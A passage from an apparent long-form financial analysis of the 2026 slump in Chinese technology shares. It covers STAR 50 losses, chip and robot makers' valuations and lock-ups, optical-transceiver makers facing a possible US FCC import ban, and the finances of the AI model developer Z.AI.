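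The same article compares the loss with South Korea's economy, which produces less than $2.4 trillion in a year. This conveys the size, but it compares a loss of wealth with a year's output. An earlier Chinese slump is a better comparison. Vishnoi and Yang (2024), in *Chinese stocks have erased more than $6 trillion since a 2021 peak*, reported a loss two and a half times as large, but it built up over about three years, while the 2026 loss took about five months.

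### Why the totals cannot be added

The three totals add up to nearly $4.6 trillion, but this sum counts many of the same losses two or three times. All three totals include a loss at the chip designer Cambricon, a member of the STAR 50. Both of Bloomberg's totals include a loss at a large optical-parts maker in Shenzhen. Only the $1.7 trillion total includes a loss at Tencent, and only the $2.4 trillion total includes one at a Shanghai bank.

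The $700 billion difference between Bloomberg's two totals does not measure the loss on mainland shares outside technology, because only the smaller total includes Hong Kong and the totals' start and end dates each differ by about a month. The mainland loss had probably grown by late November, when the CSI 300 was 3% below its 22 October level.

### Paper losses, cash and company accounts

Tiarsmith rightly calls the $480 billion a paper decline. A company's market value depends on its latest share price, which a small number of trades can set. In the earlier example, the price of a company with a billion shares drops from 50 to 30 yuan. If only a million shares trade at the new price, buyers pay sellers 30 million yuan, but the company's market value falls by 20 billion yuan because the new price applies to all the company's shares, including those nobody sold.

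The 20 billion yuan loss is therefore not money that left the market or the country. Every seller receives money from a buyer and may put it in a bank, buy other shares or take it abroad. *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* reports that foreign investors withdrew 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) through the Hong Kong link between July and September. That is less than 3% of the $480 billion loss, even though the link covers many shares outside the STAR 50. Foreigners have other ways to withdraw money, but the comparison shows that outflows can be much smaller than losses in market value.

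A fall in a company's share price does not appear as a loss in its own accounts, which record its sales, costs and profits. But a company that owns shares in another may have to record a loss when their price drops. A lower share price can still hurt a company that needs to raise money, because it must issue more shares, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. To raise 3 billion yuan, for example, it must issue 60 million new shares at 50 yuan each, but 100 million at 30 yuan.

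EconoTimes reported that analysts were also cutting their profit forecasts in October. This is a separate matter, because a company can earn less than analysts had forecast and still earn more than it did the year before.

### Did profits really rise by half?

The estimate that STAR 50 profits rose by about half comes from comparing the 40% fall in prices with the fall in the trailing price-earnings ratio, from nearly 250 to about 100. At the peak, 100 yuan of shares in the index represented about 0.40 yuan of yearly profit. In late October, the same shares cost 60 yuan and represented about 0.60 yuan.

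The inputs are round numbers, so the answer is rough. Ratios of 240 and 105 would imply a rise of 37%. Even if the ratios are exact, the calculation might be misleading for three other reasons.

Reuters did not say when the ratio reached its high, but Faisal places it at the summer peak in prices. That is very likely correct, because companies publish few results between the end of April and August, so the ratio must have risen roughly in step with prices until 30 June. Chinese companies have to publish half-year results by the end of August and third-quarter results by the end of October, so by the time of the Reuters analysis, the "past year" had moved forward by one quarter for all members and by two for some.

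This makes a 50% rise possible but steep. If a company earned the same amount in each quarter of the old period, it would have to earn three times as much in one new quarter as in the quarter it replaced to raise the yearly total by 50%. With two new quarters, it would have to earn twice as much in each. In early July, Wu (2026) reported in *‘Big Short’ 2.0?* that earnings at Chinese AI companies were already improving.

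Loss-making companies probably explain part of the jump. The Shanghai exchange, which leaves them out, put the ratio at 102 on 31 July. Adjusted for the fall in prices that month, this implies about 138 on 30 June. Reuters' figure is far higher, at nearly 250, probably because it includes the loss-makers. Including them makes total profit much more sensitive to changes in the other companies' earnings. For example, if the profitable companies earn 100 and the others lose 45, the total is 55. If the profitable companies' earnings grow by 28% and the losses stay the same, the total rises by about half, to 83.

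A change in membership could have a similar effect. The index's compilers review its members every quarter, and the September review fell within this period. If companies with zero earnings that made up a tenth of the index's value had been replaced by companies priced at 30 times earnings, the ratio would have dropped from 150, the level that unchanged profits imply, to 100 without any company earning more.

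The dates are therefore not the problem, but changes in membership could be, and the way losses are treated makes the rise look more widespread than it was. Profits at STAR 50 companies very probably did grow while their shares fell. But the index's total profit could have risen by half even if profits at most of its members grew much more slowly.

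## Chipmakers, memory makers and robot makers

Shares in China's best-known chip and robot makers fell by between a third and 70% from their highs, although all of these companies had much higher sales than a year earlier. The prices in the table are from different dates, so the falls are only roughly comparable. The late October prices predate both the November lows and the rebound that followed.

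| Company | Main products | High (yuan) | Later price (yuan) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Graphics processors for AI | 941 (December 2025) | 285 (7 December) | 70% |
| MetaX | Graphics processors for AI | 1,033 (July) | 450 (30 October) | 56% |
| Cambricon | AI chips | Above 1,520 (around July) | 913 (27 October) | Over 40% |
| Unitree | Humanoid and four-legged robots | 1,100 (19 August) | 696 (28 October) | 37% |
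| CXMT | Memory chips | At least 59 (August) | 39 (4 December) | At least 33% |

Moore Threads, MetaX and Cambricon design chips but have no factories, so they pay contract manufacturers to make the chips. SMIC is the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China.

Moore Threads peaked long before the rest of the market. It sold shares at 114.28 yuan in its December 2025 offering, and they reached 941.08 yuan on their fifth day of trading, according to Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker's First Share Unlock* (2026). The Reuters analysis in The Straits Times found that the shares had halved since July, but that excludes what investors who bought in December trading had already lost. Even so, 第一财经 reported a price of 285.05 yuan on 7 December 2026, two and a half times the offering price. The MetaX prices come from 凤凰网's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026), and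 Cambricon's late-October price comes from Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*.

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of phones, computers and servers. It was the world's fourth-largest supplier in the second quarter, with 10% of the market, according to China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026). 财联社's *长鑫科技，市值再度站上4万亿元* (2026) reported that its shares were at 59.05 yuan at midday on 27 August, valuing the company at 4 trillion yuan. The shares fell by more than a quarter in the month before Reuters published its analysis, and closed at 38.80 yuan on 3 November.

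Reuters also wrote that Unitree's shares had halved since their August debut. That was true for much of September and October, but the shares then rebounded quickly. They closed at 695.90 yuan on 28 October, more than 70% above their low, Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported.

### How Unitree's shares overshot

Unitree's shares opened at more than seven times their offering price, then fell by half within eleven trading days. The way new shares reach the market explains most of the drop, since the business can hardly have changed so much in two weeks.

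Unitree sold only about a tenth of the company in its initial public offering. It raised 6.1 billion yuan, according to 中国经济网's *宇树科技跌1.49%创新低 上个月上市募资61亿元* (2026). At 150.80 yuan a share, that is about 40 million of its 404 million shares. The offering price was already high, at 219 times 2025 earnings.

Small investors applied for 8,000 times as many shares as they could get. Since 2016, applicants in China have paid only if they win shares in a lottery. Applying for a share that will probably jump on its first day therefore carries little risk, and it makes sense to apply for as many as the rules allow. The figure is good evidence that people expected a jump, but poor evidence of how much they were ready to spend.

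Almost everyone who wanted the shares then had to buy them on the market, where very few were for sale. 金融界's *宇树科技重挫逾10%股价回撤超44%，市值跌破2500亿元* (2026) reported that by eleven o'clock on 24 August, traders had exchanged more than 17% of the tradable shares for just over 3.2 billion yuan. At that morning's prices this was about 5 million shares, which implies that only about 30 million, or 7–8% of the company, were tradable. The founder, the early investors and some institutions that had bought in the offering could not sell yet because of lock-ups, which bar sales for a fixed period after a listing.

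With so few shares available, the most enthusiastic buyers set the price. Investors who thought Unitree was worth 300 yuan a share could do little to push the price down, because China tightly restricts short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall). On 19 August the shares opened at 1,100 yuan, valuing the company at 445 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *市值蒸发超2000亿元！上市第11个交易日 宇树科技股价腰斩* (2026). That was about 1,600 times its 2025 earnings.

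Once the keenest buyers had their shares, few were left to pay more, and lottery winners had a strong incentive to sell at a huge profit. The shares closed their first day at about 845 yuan, 460% above the offering price. 东方财富网's *宇树科技连跌5日 股价跌破600元 市值较历史高点蒸发2000亿元* (2026) reports that they then fell for five days in a row. By the 14 September close of 470 yuan, anyone who had bought at the opening price had lost 57%, while a lottery winner who had kept the shares had tripled their money.

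On 20 August Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told a robotics conference that robots were not yet efficient or versatile enough for factory work. AI shares had been weak since July. Both probably made the fall worse, but a share price of 1,600 times earnings could fall without much bad news.

The October rebound shows that hopes about the distant future were still moving Unitree's share price. 张 (2026), in *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%*, reported that JPMorgan had raised its target for the shares from 300 to 995 yuan. One reason was that Wang now expected a breakthrough in robots' abilities within one to three years, after earlier saying it might take ten. At its share price on 28 October, Unitree was worth about 88 times the 3.2 billion yuan profit that JPMorgan forecast for 2028.

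### When lock-ups end

Unitree's early investors cannot have caused the fall in its share price by selling, because Chinese law bars anyone who held shares before a listing from selling them for at least a year. These lock-ups help explain why the price started so high. When they end, the price can fall, because many more shares become available and some holders have very large profits to take.

Moore Threads has had two lock-ups end, with very different results. On 7 September, one ended on 25.8 million shares that institutions had bought in the offering. These were only 5.5% of the company, but only about 30 million shares had been tradable until then, so the supply nearly doubled in a day. The share price fell by the 20% daily limit to 415.48 yuan.

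The second lock-up ended on 7 December and covered 185.9 million shares, or almost 40% of the company. The number of tradable shares rose from 56 million to about 242 million. According to 第一财经, the shares opened more than 8% lower and fell to a record low of 249.23 yuan, but closed 4.6% higher on record turnover of 9.9 billion yuan.

Investors had known the date of the second unlock for a year, which best explains why the shares did not move that day as a simple supply argument would predict. The shares had fallen by another 34% between the first unlock and 4 December, and investors who feared the second had had plenty of time to sell. Several state-backed shareholders, including a China Mobile fund, had also said they had no plans to sell for now. The company had promised to buy back shares for 500 million to 1 billion yuan, though that is at most 2% of the value of the shares that became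 tradable.

The danger may not have passed, because "no plans for now" is not a binding commitment. One early fund invested 1.9 million yuan in 2020 and now holds shares worth about 4.8 billion, so it could sell at almost any price and still make a large profit. MetaX, which listed twelve days after Moore Threads, has its own share unlock on 17 December.

### Did CXMT's offering drain the market?

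Zhang reported that brokers and fund managers partly blamed CXMT's July offering for the STAR 50's first 10% drop. The argument is reasonable because an offering, unlike ordinary trading, moves money out of the market and into the company's factories and equipment. If investors sell other technology shares to pay for the new ones, those other shares fall in price.

CXMT issued 1.003 billion extra shares at 8.66 yuan each when its underwriters used their option to sell more than planned. Chinese rules cap this option at 15% of the original offering. If CXMT's option was the maximum size, it first sold about 6.7 billion shares, or a tenth of the company, and raised about 67 billion yuan including the extra shares. That would be nearly $10 billion, over a quarter of the $37 billion that *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* gives for all domestic listings in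 2026 up to mid-October.

CXMT's 67 billion yuan offering is huge, but small relative to the market. The STAR 50's members lost roughly $310 billion in market value in July, about thirty times what CXMT raised. The offering also equals about eight minutes of trading in Shanghai and Shenzhen at the pace of 1 December, when trading had slowed and investors traded 1.9 trillion yuan of shares. Turnover is a less fair comparison because the same money can change hands many times in a week, which makes the offering look too small.

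Even that does not settle the question, because a small amount of selling can move prices a long way. The timing is better evidence. The STAR 50 was stable in August, when CXMT was trading and investors could sell other shares to buy it. It fell again from September, long after the company had raised its money. The offering may well have contributed to the July fall, but it cannot explain the later one.

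CXMT's shares absorbed much more money after they began trading. They rose 466% on their first day, according to Xinhua's *IPO, innovation and industry* (2026), so the tenth of the company on sale was worth about 330 billion yuan by that evening. But this money went to the investors who had won shares in the offering, who could then reinvest it in other technology companies.

A smaller squeeze was due in December. CXMT was to join the STAR 50 after the close on 11 December, according to 每经网's *多方资金加仓长鑫科技* (2026), and funds tracking the index would have to sell some of their other holdings to buy it.

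### Sales rose, but profits were less solid

The companies' own reports for the first nine months of 2026 show no fall in sales.

| Company | Revenue, January–September (billion yuan) | Change from a year before | Net profit, January–September (billion yuan) | Net profit, July–September (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 269.0 | +739% | 132.0 | 54.4 |
| Cambricon | 9.53 | +107% | 3.72 | 1.40 |
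| Moore Threads | 3.29 | +319% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| MetaX | 2.82 | More than doubled | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Unitree | 1.82 | +56% | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Cambricon earned more in nine months than in all of 2025, but its shares fell by over 40%, almost entirely because investors would pay less for each yuan of profit. In late October the company was worth about 135 times its profit for the past year, so it was still expensive.

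About 59% of MetaX's profit in the table came from outside its main business, mostly from financial assets. It gained 926 million yuan on those assets in the first half of the year and lost 383 million in the third quarter. MetaX had invested much more in other companies in its industry, so the fall in technology shares was likely now hurting its accounts. Its chip business improved, earning 308 million yuan in the third quarter after a small loss in the first half.

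Unitree's net profit rose 271% in the nine months, mostly because a large one-off charge for employee shares had cut the previous year's profit. Without one-off items, profit fell 19%. Costs rose faster than sales, and in the third quarter the company spent three and a half times as much on research as a year earlier. Unitree is the only company in the table whose underlying profit and share price both fell, though the research may raise profits later.

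The chip designers were also using up cash. Moore Threads' operations consumed 3.3 billion yuan in nine months, slightly more than its revenue, according to 第一财经. Its inventory had grown by 152% since the end of 2025. Cambricon's had grown by 136% to 11.7 billion yuan, more than its revenue for the period.

The companies may be stockpiling scarce parts to meet orders they expect, or they may have made chips that customers do not want. Stockpiling is more likely, because both companies had also sharply raised their advance payments to suppliers, which would be odd if chips were piling up unsold. But the expected orders may not come, and AI chips lose value quickly once a better generation comes out.

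The most worrying figure is the drop in customer prepayments at Hygon, another large Chinese chip designer. At the start of the year it held 2 billion yuan for goods not yet delivered. According to Ge, only 12 million was left by the end of September. Hygon had delivered the old orders, and customers had not placed new ones on the same terms. Its revenue still rose by 45% in the third quarter, so buyers may no longer need to pay in advance to secure chips. But if demand were weakening, a drop in prepayments would be one of the first signs.

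### Will the chipmakers end in a price war?

Wang Zhuo, a fund manager in Shanghai, told Reuters that chipmakers and AI suppliers would "eventually end up in a price war", like all other Chinese manufacturers. If Wang is right, investors were correct to pay less for the chipmakers' profits even as those profits grew.

Even a small price cut would sharply reduce Moore Threads' expected profit. The broker Guotai Haitong expects the company to earn 3.1 billion yuan in 2027 on revenue of 12.3 billion, and the broker's target price of 663 yuan a share values the company at 100 times that profit. If Moore Threads had to sell the same chips for 10% less and its costs stayed the same, revenue would fall by 1.2 billion yuan and profit by about 40%.

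Moore Threads' gross margin has already narrowed, to 53.7% in the first nine months of 2026 from 61.9% a year earlier, according to calculations in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* (卜, 2026). Price cuts may be the reason, but so may more expensive parts or a different mix of products and customers, and the company does not publish enough detail to tell. Its sales have quadrupled, so it is probably also selling to bigger customers, who usually get discounts.

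People usually reply that American export controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a newer rule requires licences to export them to certain companies in Singapore and four other countries, which makes it harder for Chinese firms to rent computing power abroad. The research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI accelerators shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's share had fallen to 34%, and Chinese makers together had more than half, according to 第一财经.

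This is a good argument about demand for Chinese chips in general, but a weaker one for any single company. Huawei, which has no listed shares, had 28% of the market. Moore Threads, MetaX, Cambricon, Hygon and several others split most of the remaining Chinese share. Chinese makers can still undercut each other, though export controls keep Nvidia from undercutting them.

A manufacturing shortage is holding off a price war for now. Advanced production lines and packaging in China cannot make enough working chips, and suppliers rarely cut prices when they can sell everything they make. But the shortage also lets the factories charge more and limits how fast the designers can grow, which is a problem for shares priced on very fast growth. If the factories catch up with demand, the designers will be able to sell far more chips, but Wang's price war will also become likely.

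Memory chips are different because DRAM is much the same from one company to another, and its price rises and falls with global supply and demand. CXMT's revenue rose more than eightfold in a year. No chipmaker can expand output that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. CXMT has signed long-term supply contracts with large customers and expects stable margins in the fourth quarter. But its newest production process in use yields at least 50% more chips per wafer, and the extra supply will eventually push prices down. Investors seem to expect this. At its share price on 4 December, CXMT was worth only about 12 times its annualized third-quarter profit, a fraction of Cambricon's multiple.

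## Optical-parts makers and the threat of a US ban

Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink Technology make optical transceivers, the parts that link the computers in a data centre. Both were among the biggest winners of the boom. By late October their shares were down roughly 60% from their highs of June and July. The Straits Times attributed the drop partly to Washington's moves towards banning their products from American data centres. Unlike the chip designers, the two companies earn nearly all their money abroad. A ban or a drop in American spending on AI would threaten much of their business, and investors worried about both for most of the decline.

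### What transceivers do

Chips compute with electrical signals, which fade quickly in copper wire at high speeds, so data centres use optical fibre for links longer than a few metres. A transceiver is a small module that plugs into a server or a network switch. A laser inside it turns outgoing electrical signals into light, and a detector turns incoming light back into electricity. The most valuable models, known as 800G and 1.6T, carry 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second.

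Every fibre link needs a transceiver at each end, and AI data centres need many links because developers split a model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips, connected through three layers of switches with one fibre link per chip at each layer, would need 300,000 links and 600,000 transceivers. Some data centres need millions, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). Each transceiver is fairly cheap. Innolight sold 18.12 million abroad in 2025 for about 34.6 billion yuan, or roughly 1,900 yuan each.

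### Sales and customers

Innolight's total revenue in 2025 was 38.2 billion yuan, 第一财经 reported, citing the prospectus for the company's Hong Kong listing. About nine tenths of that came from abroad, and the share was even higher at Eoptolink.

| | Innolight | Eoptolink |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from abroad, 2025 | 91% | 96% |
| Revenue, January–September 2026 (billion yuan) | 69.5 | 31.9 |
| Net profit, January–September 2026 (billion yuan) | 22.2 | 11.4 |
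| Net profit, July–September 2026 (billion yuan) | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| Change from a year before | +174% | +61% |
| Change from the previous quarter | +8% | −19% |

The foreign revenue percentages come from 郑 and 张 (2026), in *易中天”市值跌超1000亿元，美国禁令或扰乱光模块供应生态*, and the nine-month results come from 金融界's *光模块三巨头前三季度合计营收1061.48亿元，中际旭创净利增超两倍* (2026). Foreign revenue includes sales to Europe and elsewhere, so the American share must be smaller, though it is probably still most of the total. The research firm Counterpoint told 郑 and 张 that Chinese makers depend on foreign customers, especially American ones, for sales of their 800G and 1.6T models. Chinese cloud companies cannot get enough advanced chips to build the largest clusters, and mostly use slower modules.

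Losses of about 250 million yuan connected with its Hong Kong share sale and 440 million on shares it owns reduced Innolight's third-quarter profit, according to 张 (2026), in *中际旭创Q3营收环比增24.62%至277.69亿元，净利润环比增8.46%至85.87亿元，汇兑及投资损失拖累利润*. Operations brought in 8 billion yuan in cash over the first nine months, little more than a third of net profit. Advance payments to suppliers had grown almost twelvefold since the start of the year and inventory by 88%. Like the chip designers, Innolight was probably stockpiling for expected orders, and it would have a lot of unwanted parts if American orders stopped.

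Eoptolink's results were more worrying. Its profit fell by a fifth in one quarter while its inventory had more than doubled, and no US ban was in force to explain this.

### What the US has proposed

Most of the American measures come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms. Companies generally need its authorisation to sell electronic equipment in the United States. The FCC refuses to authorise new equipment on its Covered List, which names companies and products it considers a security risk, such as Huawei and ZTE.

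| Date (2026) | Body | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Pentagon | Put Innolight on a list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies | In force; does not stop sales to private firms |
| 22 July | FCC | Barred new devices containing certain parts from companies on the Covered List | In force since 13 October |
| 4 August (press report) | FCC | Import ban on new models of Chinese transceivers | Draft, apparently unpublished |
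| 25 September | Four senators | Bill to keep both companies' transceivers out of sensitive government systems | Introduced; not law |
| 29 October | FCC | Voted to block Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the US market | Adopted by vote |

Innolight disputes the Pentagon's designation, Electronics360 reported.

The July order began as a proposal by the FCC's chairman on 1 July. The FCC's release, *Chairman Carr Proposes to Strengthen Rules Governing Dangerous Gear* (2026), describes the proposal as extending existing prohibitions from finished products to component parts. The order refuses authorisation to a device with "logic-bearing hardware components" from a company that could not get the whole device authorised. It therefore affects a transceiver maker only if the company or its products are on the FCC's Covered List. In September the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) wrote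 that the FCC had not announced any such addition to the list, but that a ban on Chinese transceivers would probably be imposed through it.

A direct ban is the bigger threat. Reuters first reported on 4 August that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese data-centre devices, citing four people familiar with the matter (*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*, Gulf Times, 2026). The ban was meant to prevent data theft, malware and disruption at American data centres. Officials hoped to publish it and have it take effect by the end of the year, but the FCC could still change or shelve it.

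The Senate bill, S.5548, is much narrower. It names Innolight and Eoptolink but applies only to national security systems, exempts commercial cloud data centres and gives the government five years to comply. Citi thought purchases for these systems were a tiny part of the market and that neither company was deeply involved in them, according to 虎嗅网's *1700亿市值蒸发* (2026). The bill matters mainly because the secretaries of commerce and defence could add more companies, and a later law could widen the systems it covers.

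*FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports the October vote, which does not ban transceivers. The import ban was very probably still a draft on 4 December. In late October Reuters said only that Washington was moving towards one, and market reports attributed the heavy fall in optical shares on 4 December to other news.

### How much a ban would cover

Models that the FCC has already authorised could stay on sale, according to an August article on 虎嗅网. A ban would then cost little at first and more with each new generation of products. This protection would not last long, because the industry is already moving from 800G to 1.6T.

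How the FCC defines a Chinese transceiver matters even more. Innolight and Eoptolink both have factories in Thailand. If the FCC goes by the place of final assembly, the companies can supply American customers from those factories. If it goes by the origin of the main components, some Thai production might still be barred. If it goes by the nationality of the company, moving factories will not help. The trade site I-Connect007 wrote that it was too early to call the proposal a comprehensive ban, because officials had not settled this point. But an August article on 金融界 reported that the FCC planned to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, which suggests that the company's nationality would count.

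American buyers have good reason to oppose a ban. Counterpoint estimates that Innolight has about 27% of the world market for data-centre transceivers by revenue, and Chinese companies together supply about two thirds of these transceivers. The American makers Coherent and Lumentum could not replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's output within one or two years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that Counterpoint expected American cloud companies to bear much of the cost. The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group for technology companies, asked the FCC on 13 August to leave transceivers off its list.

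This makes a sudden, complete ban unlikely but does not rule out a gradual one. The United States also has leverage, because Chinese transceivers rely on signal-processing chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell.

### What lost sales would do to Innolight

The following example shows how a loss of sales would affect Innolight's profit and share price. It makes five assumptions:

- Without a ban, the company would keep earning at its third-quarter rate, which is 111 billion yuan of sales and 34.3 billion of net profit a year.
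- Production costs fall in line with sales, but research, administration and other costs stay the same. The gross margin is 46.6%, the latest figure in 中财网's *中际旭创Q3量利双增 AI光模块龙头景气延续* (2026).
- Tax takes 15% of profit, so each yuan of lost sales costs about 0.40 yuan of net profit.
- There are 1.172 billion shares, the number left after a planned cancellation.
- Investors keep paying the same multiple of this profit as on 4 August, just before the ban report reached the Chinese market. The price was then about 1,022 yuan, or 35 times the profit per share in this example.

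| Share of sales lost | Yearly profit (billion yuan) | Profit per share (yuan) | Share price (yuan) | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 29.3 | 1,022 | – |
| 25% | 23.2 | 19.8 | 690 | −32% |
| 50% | 12.1 | 10.4 | 360 | −65% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 30 | −97% |

Profit falls faster than sales because research and administration costs stay the same. In practice, Innolight would cut some of those costs and look for other customers, so the bottom row is too pessimistic. But investors would probably pay a lower multiple for a company that had lost its best market.

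JPMorgan estimated that a ban could open up around $10 billion in sales for American suppliers, 第一财经 reported. That is about 67 billion yuan, or half of Innolight and Eoptolink's combined annual sales at their January to September pace. A severe ban might therefore resemble the 50% row, at least once existing models are out of date.

Innolight's share price at the end of October was about 555 yuan, judging by the valuation in 中财网's digest of brokers' notes. That was 46% below its price on 4 August. In the example, the price would fall that much if the company were certain to lose about 35% of its sales, or had a 70% chance of losing half. Those odds are high for an unpublished measure that would spare existing models and that the biggest customers opposed. Fear of the ban is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall since August.

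### The ban or American spending?

The shares of American competitors help to show whether investors fear a US ban or a cut in spending on data centres. A ban would move orders from Innolight to companies such as Coherent, so Chinese optical shares should fall and American ones rise. A spending cut would hurt both.

Share price moves after the August report were consistent with a US ban. Shares in American optical companies jumped, while Innolight closed 7.3% lower on 5 August and Eoptolink closed 5.3% lower. Innolight had opened down almost 14%, but buyers soon returned.

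The decline had started earlier. According to the August article on 金融界, investors had spent the previous month doubting that big technology companies could keep up their spending on AI. Innolight's new Hong Kong shares fell below their offering price on their first day, 30 July. Its mainland shares had also fallen from their high, though it is uncertain by how much. 南方都市报, a Guangzhou newspaper, put the total drop by 30 October at more than 50%, and Reuters had put it at about 60% a few days before. With a price of 555 yuan, these figures imply a high of between 1,110 and 1,390 yuan, and that between a sixth and just under half of the drop came before anyone had reported the ban.

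The days with the clearest news about American restrictions account for a limited part of the loss. Innolight, Eoptolink and the parts maker TFC Optical together lost 129 billion yuan of market value by midday on 5 August, and over 170 billion on 28 September, the first trading day after the Senate bill. The two losses total about 300 billion yuan for the three companies, while Innolight alone had lost at least 650 billion from its high by the end of October.

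Even the 300 billion may overstate the direct effect. The Senate bill threatened almost none of the companies' revenue, and 虎嗅网 blamed much of that day's fall on investors who took profits after a holiday and set off further selling. But this method misses days without news, when investors may also have become more worried about a ban.

The ban and the general retreat from Chinese technology shares are more likely causes of September's selling than doubts about American spending, because the Nasdaq was still climbing. Funds held so much Innolight that any wave of selling was bound to hit it hard. By late November investors were concerned about both slower AI spending and how long business between American and Chinese supply chains could last, according to Bush Chu, who manages Chinese shares at Aberdeen Investments. Al Bayan reported his comments, which he made to Bloomberg.

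On 4 December, Innolight fell 9.1% and Eoptolink 8.2%, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. The chipmakers Cambricon and SMIC, which depend much more on Chinese customers, lost only 2.4% and 2.6%. InfoQuest attributed the wider market's fall to fading government support and caution before political meetings, but neither would hurt exporters most. The report about OpenAI's revenue is much more consistent with the exporters' larger losses. South Korean shares, which a US ban on Chinese parts would not hurt, also closed more than 5% lower that day.

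### Goldman's opposing view

Goldman Sachs was more optimistic. In October, after the ban report and the Senate bill, it published a revised recommendation list that included Innolight among dozens of Chinese AI companies. Inclusion on such a long list is a mild endorsement, but it means Goldman still saw Innolight as worth owning despite the risk.

The case for buying rests on profit forecasts. The broker's forecast in 中财网's digest puts Innolight's profit at 35.8 billion yuan in 2026 and 72.6 billion in 2027. At the end of October its shares cost 18 times the first figure and 9 times the second, far below the multiples of the chip designers. Even if profit came in at half the 2027 forecast, the shares would still cost no more than 18 times earnings, so a buyer at that price needed Innolight's profit only to hold at about its 2026 level. A ban that took half its sales or a deep cut in American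 spending would still push profit below that level.

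## AI model developers and low model prices

Shares in Z.AI, China's best-known listed AI model developer, fell 89% between 22 June and 24 November 2026, while its revenue grew several times over. Unlike the chip designers and optical-parts makers, Z.AI does not make a profit. It spends more on computing and research than customers pay it, and its operating loss was 2.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Its shareholders lost about 1 trillion yuan on paper from the June high to late November, nearly 500 times the operating loss.

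### Z.AI's share price

| Date (2026) | Price (HK$) | Fall from high | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 116.20 | – | Offering price |
| 22 June | 2,980 | – | High, during trading |
| 7 July | 1,610 | 46% | First lock-up ends |
| 17 July | 1,107 | 63% | Falls 28% in a day |
| 31 August | 1,195 | 60% | Half-year results, published that evening |
| 13 November | 412 | 86% | During trading |
| 24 November | 329 | 89% | Late morning |

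The offering price, the high and the August price come from AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), and the July prices come from 孙's *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (2026). The November prices come from 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026) and 钛媒体's *港股大模型股高开低走，智谱震幅近20%*.

Very few investors can have bought at the high. Z.AI's shares fell from HK$1,993 on 29 May to HK$1,048 by 11 June, then nearly tripled in eleven days. 龚进辉, a columnist for the technology site DoNews, attributed the early June fall partly to investors who had bought in anticipation of Z.AI joining the Hang Seng Tech Index and sold once it had. By 24 November, investors who bought on 11 June had lost 69%, while those who bought in the January offering still had almost three times their money.

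As with Unitree, a shortage of tradable shares probably exaggerated the rise, a point the economist Pan Helin made to 每经网 in July. The first lock-up covered only about 6% of the company, and the shares had lost nearly half their value by the time it ended.

Z.AI benefited from its high share price. On 13 July it finished selling 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising HK$31.4 billion, or about 27 billion yuan. That would cover more than six years of operating losses at the early-2026 rate. The investors who bought these shares had lost 30% of their money within a week and 79% by 24 November. Z.AI now holds the cash they paid, so the low share price is no immediate threat to the company, though selling more shares would now raise far less.

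### What Z.AI earns and spends

Until 2025 Z.AI earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. Most now comes from an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model running in a data centre. Customers pay by the token.

| Million yuan | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 |
| API revenue (part of the above) | 29 | 825 |
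| Gross profit | 95 | 252 |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 2,360 | 2,072 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752 | 1,964 |

Z.AI's net loss shrank mainly for an accounting reason. Before the listing, the company had to record losses as the special shares held by early investors became more valuable. 周 (2026) explains in *智谱上半年亏20亿，跑天猫卖Token能解盈利困境么？* that these became ordinary shares in January. The adjusted loss, which excludes this effect and gives a better picture of the business, was larger than a year earlier. AIX财经 calculated that the extra gross profit covered less than a third of the increase in research spending.

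Zhipu's revenue was growing much faster by the end of the summer. Its August revenue, multiplied by twelve, was $1.6 billion, according to 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That is about 900 million yuan in one month, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year.

Even at August's sales pace, Z.AI would not have been profitable with its first-half margins. It spent 2.41 billion yuan on research, marketing and administration in the first half. Six months of sales at August's pace would bring in about 5.4 billion yuan, which at the first-half gross margin of 26% would leave about 1.4 billion to cover those expenses. To break even at that pace, Z.AI would need a gross margin of about 45%, without increasing its research spending.

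At its peak, Z.AI was worth about $170 billion, or 170 times its annualised revenue in early July. On 24 November it was worth about $20 billion, or 12 times its annualised revenue in August. Sales had grown in the meantime, so the company's value fell only because investors were paying far less for each dollar of sales.

周 writes that MiniMax, the other large model developer listed in Hong Kong, has also moved to API revenue. This leaves both companies exposed to token prices.

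### How free weights push prices down

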